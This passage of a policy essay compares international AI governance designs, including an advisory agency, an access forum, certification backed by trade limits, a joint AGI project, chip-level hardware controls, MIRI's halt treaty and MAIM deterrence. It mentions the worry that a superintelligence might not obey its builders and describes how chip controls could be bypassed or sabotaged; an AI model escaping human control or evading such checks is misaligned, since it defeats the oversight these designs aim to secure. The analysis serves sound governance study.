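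Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, were involved in the UN's earlier advisory body on AI. They would start an agency with willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". They name Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states among the likely founders. The agency would eventually need the United States and China, but would not wait for them to join.

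Members would take on very few obligations. The article describes no penalty for a member that ignores the standards, and a country that did not join would lose only its part in writing them. The main beneficiaries would be the many governments that cannot assess a frontier model themselves and would otherwise adopt rules that other countries wrote without them.

The agency fits even the strong form of the non-coercion doctrine, but it does not solve one problem its proposers raise. They complain that AI companies ask for trust while resisting constraints, and they say that voluntary commitments cannot replace public authority. Yet their agency would have no authority over any company, and the governments they hope will found it control little of the world's AI computing power. The agency would depend on national parliaments to turn its standards into law. That can happen, as when California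 turned companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, but it would probably happen last in countries that want to protect a leading developer.

### Access for those who follow the rules

OpenAI's plan adds access to AI as a reward. In a Financial Times article in early July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and supply AI to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he cited aviation safety, financial standards and the IAEA as models. He argued that the forum could also restrain AI companies, which face commercial pressure to race unsafely.

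OpenAI's description of who could join changed during the year. In May it supported a US-led body that included China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report. After Altman and other AI executives had lunch with G7 leaders in Évian on 17 June, OpenAI's Chris Lehane spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

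In September, OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards. The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) says these would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI safety that week, and *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would trust Washington to define the standards. A forum of democracies would leave out China, the second-largest AI power. Bringing China in would require offering it something, most obviously the American chips that US export controls withhold.

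Lehane hoped that common standards would help to ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". Five days before the lunch, the US government, which would lead the forum, had barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. A country whose companies had built products on such models would be complying with the standards to keep access it already had, so the forum's offer could look to that country like a threat.

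Chesterman and Hall object that Altman's article never mentions the United Nations, and argue that AI companies should not set the terms on which others govern them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) would accept the offer with two changes. First, governments and civil society would help write the standards, which would also cover market behaviour, such as whether smaller developers can get computing power. Second, the standards would have to be enforceable, because voluntary compliance would make the result "only a suggestion, not a standard".

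The commentary's two models rely on different kinds of enforcement. National regulators impose the Basel III bank capital rules in their own countries, so the international committee that wrote them compels nobody. The Financial Action Task Force also pressures non-member countries by listing them. An AI forum could copy Basel and still meet the strong form of the doctrine, but its standards would bind American developers only if the US government chose to enforce them. Compliance would also be hard to check because, as SiliconANGLE notes, companies train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into.

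### Certificates backed by trade limits

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out how trade could enforce AI standards. They borrowed from civil aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force. The United States, for example, can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short of international safety standards, and China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet those standards. The AI version would work as follows:

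1. **National regulation.** Each state regulates AI within its own borders.
2. **Common standards.** An International AI Organization agrees minimum standards with the national regulators. In one version, states would have to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs), the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
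3. **Certification.** The organisation checks whether a state has put the standards into law and is able to enforce them. It certifies the state's whole jurisdiction, and never a company or a project.
4. **Import limits.** Participating states refuse goods if any AI in their supply chain comes from an uncertified jurisdiction.
5. **Export limits.** They also refuse to sell specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified jurisdictions. A certificate makes a state eligible to buy but does not guarantee a sale.
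6. **Compulsory enforcement.** As an option, a state keeps its certificate only if its own law contains these import and export limits.

Compulsory enforcement is meant to solve a free-rider problem. A state that punishes a violator loses trade, so each state would rather leave the punishing to others. If a state that fails to punish loses its own certificate, enforcement becomes the default, and states would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that this makes the system harder to launch. If a state with a large market left, others might follow, and the system could revert to its weaker version or collapse.

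Any state could apply for a certificate, and a poor state could ask the organisation to monitor its companies for it. States with leading developers would do their own monitoring, which would keep foreign inspectors away from trade secrets. A state that violated the rules would lose its certificate and, as a result, some of its trade.

The organisation would only inspect, certify and publish, which the strong form of the doctrine allows. Its members would apply the pressure, including to countries outside the organisation. A country that had exported software for twenty years could lose its customers under a standard it never accepted. That is coercion if the test is what a state had and reasonably relied on, although a long notice period would soften it.

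The plan's greatest weakness is that it covers only civilian AI. It leaves out systems that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could move its most dangerous project into the defence ministry and keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues accept the gap because they expect the serious risks to appear first in private companies and think military agreements will take longer. The import limits would also be hard to apply. Customs officers can examine an aircraft part, but they couldn't tell by examining a program whether an uncertified model had helped write it.

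Belfield later proposed a version centred on chips, which are much easier to trace. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and a state without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The American chip rule of November 2026 also restricts access to advanced chips, but it offers foreign governments no certificate for regulating AI well.

### A joint project to build AGI

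Governments could also build the most powerful AI together and forbid anyone else from building it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty for such a project. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It models the project on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964.

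The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, and very large companies could buy in later, but companies would have no vote. Members would pay for the project, share its profits and train no model above 10²⁷ FLOP without its permission. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

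Countries that stay outside fall into two groups:

- **In good standing.** These countries have not trained a model above the limit without permission or attacked a member. They get a share of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty.
- **Not in good standing.** These countries get none of this, and members cut them out of all AI-related trade.

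The profit share for well-behaved non-members is a true inducement, since they lose nothing by refusing it. But the draft's list of members-only benefits also includes the right to buy frontier chips, "e.g. H100s or better". Many countries can buy such chips today and would lose that access by staying out of the treaty, even if they broke no rule. This makes the arrangement more coercive than the word "benefits" suggests.

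The proposal tries to explain why the United States would share control of AGI when it could build it alone. Partners would contribute money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, sell those machines to China or, in the extreme case, attack American data centres. Other countries would join mainly because a purely American AGI might leave them powerless. These are strong motives, but a government that joins because it fears losing all power is hardly choosing freely.

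The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether an outsider is in good standing, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the requirement for the founders' agreement, so the United States could end up making major decisions alone too. Shares held by companies would carry no votes, so if companies bought all of the 23 per cent on general sale, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The American 52 per cent would then be slightly more than two thirds of the votes, unless the treaty counted non-voting shares as well.

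The draft also gives every founder a switch that can shut down the project's data centres, and it splits the encrypted model among the founders. These physical checks may protect the smaller partners better than their votes would.

Forethought presents the plan as tentative and lists bureaucracy, the novelty of the arrangement and the concentration of power as concerns. Concentration of power is the most serious, because the project would deliberately create the single dominant AI that defenders of divided power fear. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, in the hope that a big lead would let it slow down at dangerous moments. China, invited only as a junior member, might think it was about to lose a race.

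### Rules built into the chips

A rule that the hardware itself applies does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe AI chips that carry a second, tamper-resistant processor. An international body would approve the design, watch the factories and keep a register of chips. The processor could do three quite different jobs:

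- **Verification.** It proves a claim about how the chip has been used, for example that nobody trained a model above a certain size on it. The owner knows what the processor is proving and can refuse to give the proof.
- **Automatic rules.** It blocks forbidden work. A chip might refuse to continue a large training run until the model has passed a safety test.
- **Licences.** The chip stops working unless somebody keeps renewing its permission, so whoever issues the permission can switch off a particular user.

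Verification fits the strong form of the non-coercion doctrine, because a state that refuses to give proof faces only the responses other states choose. Licensing gives the agency a power to punish. Automatic rules are harder to classify, because a state agrees to them once and cannot break them afterwards.

A state can breach an ordinary treaty and accept the consequences, but a locked chip removes that option. This alone does not make the rule coercive, since a government may want to bind itself so that its rivals will trust it, and the ballast tanks that stopped captains from dumping oil worked in much the same way. Consent given in advance counts for less if the state had no alternative, if the rules can change without its agreement, or if it cannot leave.

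All three problems could arise here. If every maker of advanced chips adopted the lock, a country without its own chip industry could refuse it only by doing without advanced chips. In the scheme's basic version, new rules take effect only when all of a fixed group of major states have signed them cryptographically, so no state in the group would have to obey a new rule it had rejected. Smaller states would have to obey whatever the group signed, which violates the middle form of the doctrine. To leave, a state would have to manufacture unlocked chips, and Aarne and Petrie observe that no single country has the full supply chain for frontier chips.

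As safeguards, they suggest that each set of rules could expire after about three months unless the signatories renewed it, and that every chip could always allow a basic amount of computing. If a licence from any one of several major powers were enough to keep a chip running, those powers would all have to agree before they could disable anyone's chips. Under these terms, automatic enforcement remains voluntary for the states that sign the rules. For other states, it is voluntary only to the extent that they knew the rules when they bought the chips and could have bought different ones.

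Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on verification to be more stable than rules that chips enforce automatically, because a state that catches a rival cheating can immediately drop its own restraint. With automatic enforcement, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the rules could race ahead while everyone else's chips were still blocked.

Sabotage is a related danger. If inspectors tested one in every thousand finished chips, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. They would usually miss smaller batches.

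The chips also cannot detect intentions. For example, searching a network for weaknesses looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a treaty's verification body and a national regulator need substantially different things from hardware. One reason is that a regulator can usually count on its own country's police, while a treaty body may be inspecting a government that is helping to cheat.

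### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop the most dangerous work altogether. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
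| Training above 10²² FLOP but below these limits | Allowed with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s together | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

The limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 16 H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, by November 2026 a run at the limit could produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3.

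Any state could join the agreement, but an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern it. Both would have to agree before the council could act, and either could veto a decision of the technical body that runs the inspections. The two could also amend the treaty without the other parties' consent, so a government could end up bound by terms it did not accept when it joined.

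The main inducement is access to AI chips, which members could normally buy from one another and use under supervision, while sellers would normally refuse non-members. The treaty could also offer security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. The draft mentions economic sanctions for states that these incentives do not persuade.

Under Article XI, a member suspected of a breach must explain itself within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the member to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Since the council acts only by consensus, it could not find the United States or China in breach without that country's own vote.

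Article XII fills this gap by allowing the use of force. Any member that has "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence may take Protective Actions against the state responsible, whether or not that state has joined. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members should first try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, may not aim at conquest or regime change, and must stop once the danger has gone. The other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action only after it has begun.

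A member can leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be attacked if it then works on superintelligence. This design violates the weak form of the doctrine in substance because, although the council has no army, it can recommend force and the treaty authorises members to use it.

The argument for such severity is that one superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. The draft estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries did. It treats even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as intolerable. Its commentary defends the explicit threat of force by arguing that states would act anyway, and that a written rule strengthens deterrence and limits abuse. MIRI's later essay *The Coalition*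 (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany.

The draft bases the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and a training run is not an armed attack. Members can agree not to object to strikes on one another, but they cannot waive the Charter's protection of a state that never joined. The attacking state would also judge its own evidence, and a mistaken strike on a nuclear power could cause the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

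The commentary cites the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but concedes that precedents show only that states can take such action, not that it works. The strikes destroyed enrichment plants but caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium. A strike on a data centre might work better because it would destroy the chips themselves, but a government that expected one would have good reason to scatter and hide its chips.

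Critics also worry that keeping track of chips and AI researchers would help authoritarian governments. The draft replies that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could give unrivalled power to as few as one to ten people. This reply fits poorly with the main danger the draft describes, that nobody could make a superintelligence obey.

A more practical difficulty is that the draft may be out of date. It would control training but mostly leave people free to run existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for standards on recursive self-improvement. If current models can already do a large share of the research, the treaty would also have to police how people use them, which the draft predicts would be much more intrusive.

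### Deterrence without an agency

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, combines deterrence, competitiveness and nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states). The deterrence part describes a standoff between great powers that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain lasting dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing the data centres. Each power expects this, so none makes the attempt.

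States neither join MAIM nor consent to it. A state takes part only if it can sabotage others, which leaves out weaker states. Because MAIM has no international body, it technically breaks none of the three forms of the non-coercion doctrine, although it relies on force more than any other proposal here.

Proponents of MAIM argue that it needs no trust, inspectors or treaty. They think rivals would be tempted to sabotage a bid for dominance regardless of any agreement, so it would be better to make the threat clear and predictable.

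An important weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress towards superintelligence happens gradually inside buildings that also do ordinary work. Rivals would have to decide how much progress is too much, and they might disagree. Sabotage might also only delay a project if its owner keeps copies of the models elsewhere.

MIRI argues that deterrence cannot work against leaders convinced they will win the race and control the result. It would therefore remove the means of building superintelligence rather than rely on fear alone. Yet the commentary on MIRI's own treaty calls a "deterrence regime" core to the agreement's effectiveness, so the treaty shares some of this weakness. On nonproliferation, the essay cites the policy researcher Helen Toner on how hard it is to contain dangerous AI while the most advanced models keep improving.

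Aarne and Petrie suggest a milder version of MAIM in which each bloc can switch off much of the other's AI hardware through licences built into the chips. A state that was falling behind could then bargain for a slowdown or a share of the technology without bombing its rival. But each bloc would first have to agree to give its rival this power, and MAIM is meant to work without that kind of agreement.

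### What each design assumes about the danger

Each proposal makes sense if its authors are right about how the danger would arise.

| Design | Assumption about the danger |
|---|---|
| Advisory agency | Most harm comes from ignorance, weak regulators and unaccountable companies, and there is time to correct mistakes |
| Access forum | Companies and countries would like to be careful but fear losing ground, and access is worth more to them than cutting corners |
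| Certification | Serious harm starts in badly regulated countries, mostly in civilian projects, and the world can survive some breaches |
| Joint AGI project | Somebody will build superintelligence soon, and the worst outcomes are a reckless race or one country in control |
| Rules in chips | Dangerous work needs many specialised chips, and some states will cheat if they can |
| Halt treaty | Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and one is enough to kill everyone |
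| MAIM | The greatest danger is a rival's dominance, and rivals will see it coming in time to stop it |

The joint project and the halt treaty are based on similar forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon unless governments intervene. They recommend opposite policies because they differ on whether a careful builder with a large lead could make it safe. If so, a monopoly that can slow down without losing its lead is worth its risks; otherwise, it would only determine who causes the disaster.
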